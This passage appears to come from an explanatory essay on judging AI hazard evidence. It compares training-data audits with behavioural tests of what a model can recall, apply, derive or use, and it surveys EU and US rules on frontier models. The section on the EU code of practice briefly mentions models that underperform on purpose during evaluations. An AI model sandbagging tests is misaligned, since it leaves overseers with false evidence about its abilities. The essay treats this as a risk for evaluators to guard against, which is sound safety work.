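If both methods overlook half of the able models, the two results together are no more reassuring than the clean audit seemed on its own. If all such audits and tests missed the same 10% of able models, the chance that a model is able would never fall below about 4%, however many it passed. Lowering it further would require evidence with different weaknesses. For example, a separate team could draw up its own list of hazards, or the evaluators could replace exam questions with complete tasks.

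Specialists disagree about how far to take such calculations. Goemans and colleagues suggest that attaching probabilities to each claim in a safety case might make the case more accurate. Barrett and colleagues used the same reasoning as these calculations, asking whether each piece of evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, but they reported the answers in words such as "weak" and "moderate". They thought numbers would be too subjective and that the pieces of evidence overlapped too much. Their caution is sensible for a real decision, but the calculation still shows which assumptions matter. Here, the size of the shared blind spot matters more than the exact quality of the audit.

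### Which method answers which question?

| Question | What a data audit can establish | What a behavioural test can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Was the text present? | Usually a direct answer, except for rewordings, translations and fragments that the search can't recognise | Very little, unless the model reproduces the text |
| Can the model recall it? | A rough prediction for common facts and a poor one for rare facts | Yes, if the model states it. A failure means much less without strong elicitation |
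| Can the model apply it? | Little, because models learn many skills from harmless text | A direct answer for tasks similar to those in the test |
| Can the model derive it? | Whether the answer was available to copy | Whether the model reaches the answer |
| Can the model use it from a search? | Almost nothing, because the text arrives after training | A direct answer, if the test includes a realistic search tool |
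| Can the model help a novice? | Almost nothing | A direct answer only from a trial with novices and a comparison group |

Only the question of whether a model can derive hazardous information needs both a data audit and a behavioural test. A correct answer in a test might come from memory, and a corpus search can't show what a model can work out. If the answer is missing from the corpus and the model still produces it without a search tool, derivation is the most likely explanation.

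For the other questions, the audit is most useful as a guide to testing, because evaluators can use the list of what the filter removed to choose which facts to ask about. They can also ask about closely related facts that the filter left in. If the model does badly on both sets, the reason may be poor elicitation or a general weakness, so the result is weaker evidence that the filter worked. Evaluators should repeat the tests whenever the developer fine-tunes the model or connects it to new tools, since the original audit covers neither.

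### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a European Commission template that asks for the main sources, such as large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most text. The summary is mainly meant to help people with a legitimate interest, including copyright holders, enforce their rights. It could show that a developer used a large collection of biology papers, but not whether the collection contained a particular finding or whether the developer filtered it out. The Act also requires technical documentation of how the developer selected and cleaned its data, which regulators can request but the public can't.

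Developers of the most capable models, those that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate the model itself, including with adversarial tests. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to help show that they comply. The code lists reviews of training data, for instance for signs of tampering, as one source of background information, and data filtering as a possible safety measure. Separately, signatories commit to state-of-the-art evaluations with strong elicitation, which should guard against models that underperform on purpose.

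American state laws on frontier models concentrate on companies' procedures. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and to summarise those assessments when they release a new model. New York's RAISE Act will also require published safety frameworks from January 1, 2027, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), but these audits cover the developer, not necessarily its training data. A separate Californian law, AB 2013, does address data directly. As enacted in 2024, it requires developers of generative AI to publish a general description of their datasets, including whether and why they cleaned or modified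 them.

None of these rules treats evidence about training data as a substitute for testing. The EU comes closest to requiring both, but its public summary and its safety evaluations serve different purposes, and nothing obliges a developer to search its corpus for hazardous knowledge and compare the findings with its test results. SB 53 leaves the choice of evidence largely to the developer. A company could cite a filtering record in its framework, and outsiders would have to judge the record's value from whatever the company published.
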